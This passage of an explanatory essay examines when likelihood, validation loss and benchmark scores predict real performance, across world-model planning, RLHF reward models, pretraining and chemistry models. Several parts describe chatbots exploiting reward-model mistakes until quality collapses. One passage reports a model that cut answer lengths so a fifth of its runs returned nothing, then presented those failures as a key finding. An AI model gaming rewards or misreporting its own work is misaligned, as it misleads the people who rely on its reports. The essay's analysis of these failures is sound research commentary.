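Here s is the current state (for example, the position and speed of a robot's joints), a is the action, s′ is the next state, r is the reward and θ is the model's parameters. The training sum runs over recorded data, while the control sum runs over the steps of a plan inside the model. Because the training formula doesn't include reward, an error that ruins the plan lowers the model's likelihood no more than a similar error that doesn't affect the plan.

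To measure the effect of this mismatch, Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They scored each model's log-likelihood on three kinds of validation data and measured the reward obtained with it over ten trials. On recordings of expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. The trend weakened as the validation data covered more of the possible states, and there was no clear trend on data that covered the whole range, probably because a controller that does the task well never reaches most of those states. It would therefore be better to validate on the states a good controller visits, but an engineer may have no recordings of them until she has built such a controller.

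The best time to stop training also differed between reward and likelihood. In cartpole, the reward from some types of model peaked and then fell while the validation likelihood was still slowly improving.

One constructed example started with a cartpole model that had a validation log-likelihood of 4.827. (The log-likelihood can be positive because the states are continuous, and a probability density can exceed 1.) Planning with this model earned a reward of 176. A search algorithm then changed only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, to make the reward as low as possible without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions were nearly the same except around the 25th step.

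This proves that a model with a good likelihood can produce a bad controller, but not that this happens often, since the algorithm was searching for such a model. The search also used the validation likelihood as a constraint, so the altered model's score was no longer truly held-out.

Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to data near the best path through the task. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance.

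### Why a search finds the errors

Suppose an engineer has a model that predicts the scores of 1,000 plans for a robot. The true scores of 990 plans are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the model predicts them perfectly. For the other ten, it predicts 120 when the true score is 20. Its average error is 1 point. But a planner that picks the plan with the highest prediction always gets one of those ten and scores 20, whereas picking at random would score about 50 on average.

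Another model is wrong by 5 points on every plan, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Its average error is five times as large, yet the plan it rates highest always has a true value of at least 90. The engineer would choose the wrong model if she compared their average errors on randomly chosen plans.

The damage depends on how many plans the planner considers. If it considers 16 random plans, they include at least one of the ten bad ones 15% of the time, rising to 99% if it considers 500.

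A standard result limits how far a model's predicted return, meaning its total reward, can be from the true one. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give it in this form:

|predicted return − true return| ≤ c√ε_M + 2c√ε_π

Here ε_M measures how much the model's predictions differ from reality on the kind of data used for training, and ε_π measures how much the new policy (the rule for choosing actions) differs from the one that collected the data. The constant is c = √2 γR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. Improving held-out likelihood on ordinary data reduces ε_M but not ε_π, and ε_π grows when a planner searches for behaviour better than any in the data.

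The bound is too loose to predict actual errors. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, c is about 127, although the return itself can't exceed 10.

### World models in 2025 and 2026

Newer world models often learn from video. They compress each image into a list of numbers and predict the next list. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested whether better one-step prediction still leads to better plans in such a model. They continued training a published model for five more epochs, or passes through the data, and repeated this three times. Because each model has its own internal scale, they converted its predictions into physical positions before measuring the error on held-out episodes. These are the results for PushT, a task in which the system pushes a block to a target:

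| Extra epochs | One-step error (thousandths) | Planning success | Success where training data were sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.34 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 2.27 | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 2.11 | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 2.07 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 2.03 | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 2.01 | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch reduced the error by 32% and raised success by 4.4 points. Over the fifteen checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Success in the sparse regions stayed below 90%, so planning still had room to improve.

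This is weaker evidence of a plateau than it looks. From epoch 1 to epoch 5, the error fell by only another 11%. If a given drop in error raised success by as much as it did in the first epoch, this would add about 1.5 points, and Cheung and He say their tests can't detect effects smaller than about 4 to 7 points. The results from another task, TwoRoom, are harder to explain this way, because the error fell by 93% while success changed by −0.7 points, give or take about 4.

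In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) report a more dramatic failure in LunarLander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft gently. They trained world models on 872 games played by people, then had a planner use each saved checkpoint to land. In five of eight training runs with identical code but different random seeds, the planner's landings improved and then got much worse, while validation loss kept improving. In one comparison of five runs, the run with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best landings.

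They then looked for a measurement on recorded data that could predict a collapse. They computed 27 measurements and summarised each in four ways, giving 108 candidates. None passed a test that allowed for the number of candidates. The best one's correlation with the planner's results had an absolute value of 0.82 on the original runs, but in twelve new runs its correlations with two measures of those results were only −0.17 and −0.09. One random seed led to a collapse on one graphics card but not on another.

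Smolyanskiy and Shock found that the planner's plans stayed about equally close to the training data in healthy and collapsed runs. This suggests that the collapses didn't happen because the planner had learned to exploit model errors far from the recorded games. However, their check covered only the flight before touchdown, so it could have missed errors in the landing itself. They also found that the models largely failed to predict crashes, giving a reward of −7 to −10 when the true reward was −100. This was true of healthy runs too, so it can't explain why only some runs collapsed.

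An agent trained entirely inside one checkpoint of the same kind of world model still scored about as well as one trained in the real game, while using about 1/65 as much game data. But Smolyanskiy and Shock could identify the best stage of training only by running the planner in the game, and they recommend setting aside a small budget for such tests.

A learned model can be more reliable when nothing is optimised against it. *ProWorld* (2026) uses a video model to estimate how often existing robot policies succeed. The policies are already fixed, so no planner can exploit the model's errors. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other models.

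Even so, the estimated success rates were too high for bad policies. Adding examples of failure to the training data reduced this bias. For a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time, the fitted trend gives an estimate of 26% without the failure data and 19% with them.

More search can also improve performance, as it did in *World-in-World* (2025) when the planner simulated more possible futures per episode. In that study, success depended more on how precisely the video model responded to actions than on how good the video looked. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that judging world models by visual quality repeats the mismatch that Lambert and colleagues described.

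### Repairing the mismatch

One way to repair a world model is to train it on the situations its planner creates. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes two methods for planners that use the model's gradients to improve a plan. One gathers new training data as the planner acts, so the model learns what happens when the robot follows the planner's plans. The other alters expert recordings to make the model's error as large as possible, then trains the model on the altered versions.

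Another approach is to train models to predict how valuable each state is, so that errors with no effect on reward matter less. A model for a robot that stacks boxes, for example, wouldn't be penalised for getting the colour of the wall wrong. This is the most common approach in the 46 papers on repairs that Wei and colleagues reviewed.

When training a model to predict improves its behaviour, better prediction may not be the cause. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained language-model agents to predict what they would observe after an action. In one condition, it replaced the correct observations with mismatched ones. The agents became much worse at prediction but kept a substantial part of their improvement on tasks, so some of the benefit must have come from the additional training itself. Cheung and He similarly found that an extra training objective that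 seemed to improve their model was no better than five more epochs of ordinary training.

### Preference data and reward models

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers often train chatbots with a reward model. They show people, or another AI system, two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. They then fit a model that gives each answer a score r, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula:

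P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The log-likelihood is the sum of log P over all recorded choices. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 73%, and the NLL for the pair is 0.31. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the chatbot is called the policy.

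Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy instead of likelihood. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. It doesn't depend on the size of the difference, so a preferred answer that scores 0.01 higher counts as much as one that scores 10 higher.

### Equal accuracy, unequal teaching

The size of the difference matters a great deal in training. Suppose a chatbot gives a good answer to some question half the time and a passable one the other half, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score these answers as follows:

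| Answer | Chatbot's probability | Score from model X | Score from model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Passable | 50% | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Gibberish | almost 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both models rank every pair correctly, so both have 100% accuracy, and their scores cover the same range. But the variance of the scores over the answers the chatbot actually gives is 0.16 with model X and only 0.0001 with model Y.

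The further an answer's score is above the chatbot's average, the more reinforcement learning raises the answer's probability. The good answer scores 0.40 above average with model X and 0.01 above average with model Y. In a simple chatbot with one adjustable number per answer and a step size of 1, one update raises the probability of the good answer to 60% with model X and to 50.2% with model Y. The same improvement takes about 40 times as long with model Y.

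Held-out likelihood could reveal this problem if some test pairs compared a good answer with a passable one. Model X would have an NLL of 0.37 on such a pair, while model Y would have 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 from guessing by coin flip.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time for a given improvement is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The variance also depends on the chatbot, so the best reward model for one chatbot may be a poor choice for another. Model Y, for example, would work well for training a chatbot that often wrote gibberish.

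They tested this on a small language model with six reward models. One had perfect accuracy but low variance, because they had made it by taking the scores they treated as the truth and squeezing them closer together. These are the correlations with the improvement in true reward after one epoch:

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers | −0.28 |
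| Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. There were only six reward models, so the artificial one strongly influences the correlations. The true reward also came from another reward model, not from people, and training lasted only one epoch. Razin and colleagues found that, in longer training, improvement with the less accurate models levelled off sooner than with the true reward and could reverse, as the chatbot learned to exploit their mistakes.

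### From benchmark scores to trained chatbots

The clearest evidence that accuracy helps comes from best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes several answers and the reward model picks one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require picking the one correct answer out of four. Each model then chose among 16 answers to questions from other tests in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024), an older benchmark, also reports that better reward models choose better answers in code and mathematics.

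Choosing among 16 answers is a mild form of search, like the planner that compared only 16 plans. The chatbot doesn't change, so the reward model scores only the kind of answer the chatbot already writes. Reinforcement learning searches much harder and keeps changing the answers that the reward model has to score.

Malik and colleagues also trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning with 17 different reward models. It started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests:

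| Type of reward model | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Chatbot's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the chatbot, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately trained badly | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different family or different training prompts | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 |

The benchmark identifies the worst reward models, one of which made the chatbot much worse. But among the nine suitable ones, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made practically no difference to the chatbot. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, barely improved the chatbot.

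The correlation between the two scores is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. The second figure is more relevant to a developer choosing among published reward models, since few people would publish a model trained on reversed preferences. But much of the negative correlation comes from the mismatched family and prompts, so she could avoid the problem by training her own reward model from the same starting point as her chatbot. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the method behind a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

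Their figures also leave out some of the possible damage, because they report the best checkpoint from each training run. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows how much a chatbot can decline after its best point. Its reward models, or judges, were language models that wrote their verdicts as text, some after reasoning. With a judge that had been trained for judging and reasoned before each verdict, the chatbot's quality rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At that point, a chatbot trained using a judge without that training had a rating of 542. Training the judge still gave better peaks overall. With judges that stated only a verdict, the chatbot's rating peaked at 961 when the judge had been trained and 476 when it had not.

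*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and training results among the top reward models. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A chatbot trained with one kept improving, while the performance of a chatbot trained with the other collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

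Lai and colleagues suspected that the bad reward model often chose the right answer for the wrong reason. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly chooses the kinder reply but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. A chatbot trained with such a judge could learn to write bullet points instead of kind replies. On one benchmark, 59% of the bad reward model's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the good one.

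They then compared two scores as predictors of the trained chatbot's quality. One was ordinary accuracy, and the other counted a verdict only if both the choice and the reasoning were right:

| Benchmark | Correlation for accuracy | Correlation for accuracy with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.963 |

The large gap depends heavily on the run that collapsed. For the six other reward models with published results, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for accuracy with sound reasoning. Ordinary accuracy therefore predicted quality fairly well when the run didn't collapse, and checking the reasoning was most useful for spotting the reward model that would cause a collapse. Six models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference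 reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

### Errors that do no harm

Reinforcement learning exploits only some of the errors in a reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by their effect on training. An error in an answer's score is usually harmless if the answer still scores below the chatbot's average, because training makes that answer less likely anyway. The error also has little effect if the chatbot almost never gives the answer. Errors are dangerous when they give high scores to bad answers that the chatbot is fairly likely to give.

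Some errors in the reward model even help training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the chatbot starts out giving the mediocre answer much more often than the best one. If the reward model scores every answer correctly, training first makes the mediocre answer dominant, and the chatbot may then keep giving it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training moves the chatbot directly towards the best answer.

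Shang and colleagues used this idea to improve the accuracy measure. Their version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers score below the chatbot's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and correlated several accuracy measures with the resulting improvement. Their version usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But in their main experiment, no measure had a correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

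They also tested whether partial credit helps when a chatbot has to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the chatbot at the start, giving half the reward for following each could teach it only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either scheme tended to work. A developer therefore can't use held-out accuracy alone to judge how much a reward model's errors matter, because this also depends on which answers her chatbot already gives.

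## Validation loss and benchmark scores of language models

Developers pretrain a language model on a large amount of ordinary text before they use a reward model to shape it into a chatbot. They judge pretraining mainly by validation loss, the model's average NLL on text they kept out of training. Validation loss is a measure of held-out likelihood, and it is one of the most successful proxies in machine learning. Among models pretrained on the same data, the one with the lower loss is usually more capable on average. Loss is a weaker guide when the training data differ, when the models will be trained further, or when the developer cares about one particular task.

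### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability it gives to a whole text is a product:

P(text) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of a token given the true tokens before it, so validation loss measures one-step prediction. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.9 and 0.02, their NLLs are 0.69, 1.39, 0.11 and 3.91, and the loss is the average, 1.52.

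Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is 4.6, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens each time. Models always rank in the same order by perplexity as by loss, but small gaps are easier to picture in perplexity.

Neither number is suitable for comparing models that split text into different tokens. Suppose one model splits a 12-letter word into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into four tokens and gives each 1/8. Both give the word a probability of 1/4,096, but their perplexities are 16 and 8. Bits per byte instead divides the total NLL, in base-2 logarithms, by the length of the text in bytes. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, so the word is 12 bytes long. The total NLL is 12 bits for both models, so both score 1 bit per byte.

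### One curve from loss to ability

Validation loss should track ability, because a model can't reliably predict the word after "The capital of Australia is" without knowing some geography, or the last line of a worked sum without some arithmetic. Predicting varied text requires thousands of such skills. Loss can also be measured very precisely. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, whereas a validation set of 100 million tokens typically gives the loss to within about 0.001.

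In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested the relation on models with quite different training. They studied what to do when a developer has more computing power than text to use it on. Their models had between 14 million and 600 million parameters and trained on 30 million to 30 billion tokens of fresh text. Many runs extended this training by repeating the same text or adding paraphrases of it written by another language model, for example as a list of questions or a table.

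The researchers measured each model's loss on held-out documents from the same source, then compared it with results on two groups of benchmarks. For five tests of language understanding and common sense, they used average accuracy. On harder tests, such as mathematics and programming, models this small score close to chance, so they measured bits per byte on the correct answers instead. In each group, all the runs fell on a single curve relating loss to benchmark results. Once a model's loss was known, knowing its size or whether it had trained on repeated text or paraphrases did not help predict its results.

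The paraphrases make this result more impressive because the models that used them were trained on text in a noticeably different style. But all the text came from one corpus, and both curves show averages over several tests. The curve for the harder tests is also less informative than it looks because it compares one held-out likelihood with another.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found the same relation across a wider range of changes. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), Mayilvahanan's team found that models with equal pretraining loss have equal abilities as long as the pretraining data are the same. This holds even if the models differ in size, architecture, training settings or the way they split text into tokens. A developer could therefore compare two architectures by training both on the same text and choosing the one with the lower loss.

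A developer who compares two architectures using small models would need to tune both carefully first. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Among models with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% among models with 134 million. A developer who tries only a few settings for each architecture may pick one because its settings happened to be better.

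### Predicting the loss of a larger model

Loss has another advantage, which is that developers can estimate it before they train a model. The usual formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. With the values that Qin and colleagues fitted, a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.35 + 0.67 + 0.68, or about 2.7. Training on more text reduces the last term. Repeating the same 12 billion tokens also reduces it, but according to their fitted law, even endless repetition is equivalent to only about 48 billion fresh tokens for a model of this size, which would lower the loss to about 2.4.

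These predictions are too rough for choosing between models with similar losses. Qin and colleagues fitted their law only to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error was about 8%, which is more than 0.2 at a loss of 2.7. Developers often choose between models whose losses differ by about 0.02.

Tuning matters here as well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, 4 or 16 settings per model size were too few to reveal any pattern in how loss fell with size. The pattern appeared with 64 settings and gave accurate predictions with 256.

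### Single tasks are less predictable

Suppose a developer wants a model that answers questions about everyday situations and doesn't care about its average over many benchmarks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of various sizes on several corpora. They looked for tasks where the score closely followed a simple curve:

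score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Benchmark scores improved steadily as validation loss fell on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to follow or showed no trend.

This is consistent with the finding that equal loss means equal ability. Suppose every model with a loss above 2.5 fails a task and every model below 2.5 passes it. Two models with the same loss then always get the same result, but nobody who had seen only models with losses of 3.0 and 2.8 could have predicted the jump. The 39% measures how often a developer could extrapolate from such a curve, which is harder than comparing two finished models.

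Average scores can also be smooth when scores on single tasks aren't. If a model gets about half the questions right on a 100-question test, its score has a standard error of 5 points. The average over 46 such tests has a standard error of about 0.7. Some tasks may therefore look noisy because their tests are short, rather than because the abilities they test are unrelated to loss, though chance can't easily explain tasks where larger models do steadily worse.

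The test's format matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from another group, which used some of the same corpora but different prompts and model designs. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. On the reading test BoolQ, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues excluded one test because the software's answer key was wrong. The share of predictable tasks could therefore be quite different with other tests or better measurements.

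### The choice of validation text

To compare training corpora, a developer must choose a text to measure the loss on, and this choice can determine the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. They measured each model's loss on C4 and on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

Models trained on RedPajama scored higher on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, than models trained on C4 with the same loss on C4 text. When Lourie and colleagues compared models with the same loss on code instead, the C4 models scored higher. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, the two training corpora looked identical when loss was measured on one validation text and very different when it was measured on the other.

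This probably happens because RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A hypothetical pair of models shows how the ranking can reverse:

| Training text | Loss on web text | Loss on code | CoQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages only | 3.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Web pages and code | 3.1 | 1.2 | 50% |

The two models are equally good at CoQA, but which one's curve looks better depends on the validation text. The model trained with code looks better on web text because it reaches 50% on CoQA at a higher loss, while the web-only model looks better on code, where it reaches 50% at a much higher loss. A developer who picked the model with the lower loss would also choose differently depending on the validation text, and neither choice would reflect a difference in CoQA performance.

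The highest-quality training corpus may not give the lowest loss, even when every model is scored on the same validation text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, 2025) trained billion-parameter models on web text of low, medium and high quality. Higher-quality text substantially improved benchmark results, but the models trained on medium-quality text had the lowest validation loss.

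### Better results after fine-tuning at a worse loss

After pretraining a language model, developers usually fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tested whether the model with the lowest pretraining loss is also the best one to fine-tune.

They varied weight decay, which shrinks every parameter θ slightly at each training step:

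θ ← θ − γ × λ × θ

Here γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks the parameters by 0.003%. Han and colleagues pretrained five groups of models from two families, Llama-2 and OLMo-2. Within a group, the models had the same size and training data and differed only in weight decay. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, including six that require written-out reasoning. These are the best values they found, judged by pretraining loss and by average results on the reasoning tasks:

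| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A developer who chose the model with the lowest loss would have picked the best one to fine-tune in only one of the five groups. In the last group, weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064 (perplexities of 13.6, 13.7 and 15.0). The two models with higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the model with the lowest loss.

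Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay leaves information in a form that is easier to reuse. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to identify the topic or sentiment of a text from the models' activations. The classifiers were generally more accurate for models with stronger weight decay, which also overfitted their pretraining text less. Both findings fit the explanation, but neither proves that it is why these models fine-tuned better.

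Loss was still useful for rejecting bad models. A weight decay of 10 substantially worsened loss, and models with lower loss generally did better after fine-tuning. Each group had at most ten models, so the strength of that relation is uncertain. The result also may not apply to the largest commercial models, which train on far more text. Han and colleagues think the benefit of a much lower loss may outweigh the effect in those models.

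### Accuracy that rises as the loss gets worse

A model that sees the same text too many times starts to overfit, and its validation loss goes up. Ni and colleagues found that stopping training at that point, as developers often do, can be too early. They trained a billion-parameter model on 1.5 billion tokens, repeated 64 times, and its accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving after the validation loss began to rise.

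The reason is that loss depends on the absolute probability of a text, while a multiple-choice answer depends only on which option is more probable than the others. Suppose these are a model's average NLLs on the right and wrong answers to a set of two-choice questions:

| Stage of training | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| After more repetition | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

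Both answers have become less probable, so the loss is worse, but the gap between them has grown. If the gap is normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy rises from 58% to 79%. Ni and colleagues measured the gap on real benchmarks and found that its average kept growing after the model had started to overfit. They think the loss rises because the model becomes overconfident about some pieces of text, so its occasional wrong guesses there add a lot to the loss.

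This is a clear exception to the rule that equal loss means equal ability. In a run like this, the loss falls and then rises, so the model reaches the same loss twice. It is more accurate the second time, although its size, architecture and training data haven't changed. Qin and colleagues found a single curve that included models that saw their text up to 64 times, but they chose the learning rate and weight decay to minimise validation loss, so their models probably overfitted much less.

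Ni and colleagues also saw accuracy decline with enough repetition. A developer who treats a rising loss as a warning should check benchmark scores before stopping training.

Researchers also can't always use loss to compare different kinds of model. Ni and colleagues mainly studied diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Researchers can compute only an upper bound on such a model's loss, so its perplexity isn't directly comparable with an ordinary model's. Accuracy can still be compared directly. With a billion tokens of training text, a diffusion model reached 56% on HellaSwag, while an ordinary model reached 41%.

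### Models that read molecules

The relation between loss and ability is weaker in chemistry. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of symbols (ethanol is CCO) and train a language model to fill in hidden symbols. They then use the model to predict properties such as whether a molecule acts against HIV.

Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested such models on 36 prediction tasks. They varied the model's size, the amount of data and the length of training separately. Each of the three lowered the validation loss, but they had different effects on the tasks:

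- **Larger models** usually did better on the tasks, so loss was a good guide.
- **More data** helped at first, up to about 2.7 billion tokens. The next increase, to 5.3 billion, brought little benefit and made some results worse.
- **Longer training** soon stopped helping. Performance peaked before the model had gone through its data once, although the loss kept falling for all four passes.

To study longer training, they saved 17 checkpoints from one run and tested each with ordinary fine-tuning and with a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged and fits only a simple formula to its activations. With the probe, checkpoints with lower loss tended to predict the property less accurately on 26 of the 36 tasks.

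The loss also fell on the molecules used in the tasks, so the model was getting better at predicting their symbols while its activations became less useful for predicting their properties. Unfamiliar molecules therefore don't explain the decline. Sagawa and Kojima suggest that long training fits the model too closely to filling in symbols.

The 26 results aren't independent, because they come from a single run of a small model with 4.87 million parameters, and 24 of the 36 tasks are about quantum chemistry. These results give chemists a good reason to test several checkpoints before using one, but they aren't enough to show how often longer training is harmful.

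### From benchmark scores to real work

Benchmarks are themselves proxies for how useful a model is at work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A high score on the index doesn't mean a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, which included the two models at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

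Epoch published an earlier round of these tests in October 2026. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65% on such tasks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives their index scores as 164 and 166. The two models were therefore nearly tied on the index and tied on the tasks, but one pair is too few to show how often models with similar index scores perform equally well on the tasks.

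Models that tie on the overall index can still differ by subject, because a single score combines different strengths. Lee also reports scores by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. An employer who needs a programmer would care more about the software engineering scores than about the overall index.

Epoch's grade is the share of checklist items that the work satisfies, and 100% means that Epoch would be happy to automate the task. Hong and colleagues point out that a model can score 65% by getting the easier items right and still produce work that Epoch would reject. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Much of the rest of such a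 report could be fine, but a reader who trusted it would be misled.

The October round also had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each task counts for about 9 points of the average, so two tasks that one model completes and the other fails entirely would produce an 18-point gap. All the tasks come from one employer, whose staff judge matters of taste such as whether a chart is cluttered. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the average understates how much of Epoch's work models can do.

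Overall scores on a larger set of professional tasks can hide weaknesses too. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. An employer who chose it for its overall rank could be disappointed if she needed it mostly for programming, so she should also try the leading models on her own tasks.

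### Decisions that loss can settle

A developer who has one corpus and wants good average ability can choose an architecture, model size or learning rate mostly by validation loss, as long as she tunes each candidate properly and avoids overfitting. Validation loss then takes less compute to measure than a set of benchmarks, and it is more precise.

Validation loss can't determine which of two corpora a developer should buy, because the answer may depend on the validation text. She could instead train a small model on each and compare them on the tasks she cares about. If she plans to fine-tune, she can use loss to discard the clearly bad models, then fine-tune several of the rest, which usually costs far less than pretraining another one. She has to test directly for a particular behaviour, such as noticing that an experiment has failed.

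## When a likelihood score limits simulation error

Models with good likelihoods produced good simulations in some of these cases but not in others. Information theory explains part of this pattern. A held-out score close enough to perfect guarantees accurate simulations, but for a contact network nobody can reach such a score or verify that they have.

### What a held-out score measures

Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far a model's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p:

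KL = Σ p(x) × log[p(x) / q(x)]

The sum runs over everything that could happen. KL is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. On new data from the same source, a model's expected NLL splits into two parts:

expected held-out NLL = Σ p(x) × log[1 / p(x)] + KL

The sum on the right is the entropy of the data, which is the score a perfect model would get. It is high when the data are hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the chance that two pupils meet on a given day:

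| Pair | True chance | Model's chance | Expected NLL | Entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben | 50% | 60% | 0.714 | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| Chloe–Dev | 90% | 70% | 0.441 | 0.325 | 0.116 |

The model's error is twice as large for Chloe and Dev, but its NLL is much better because their meetings are easier to predict.

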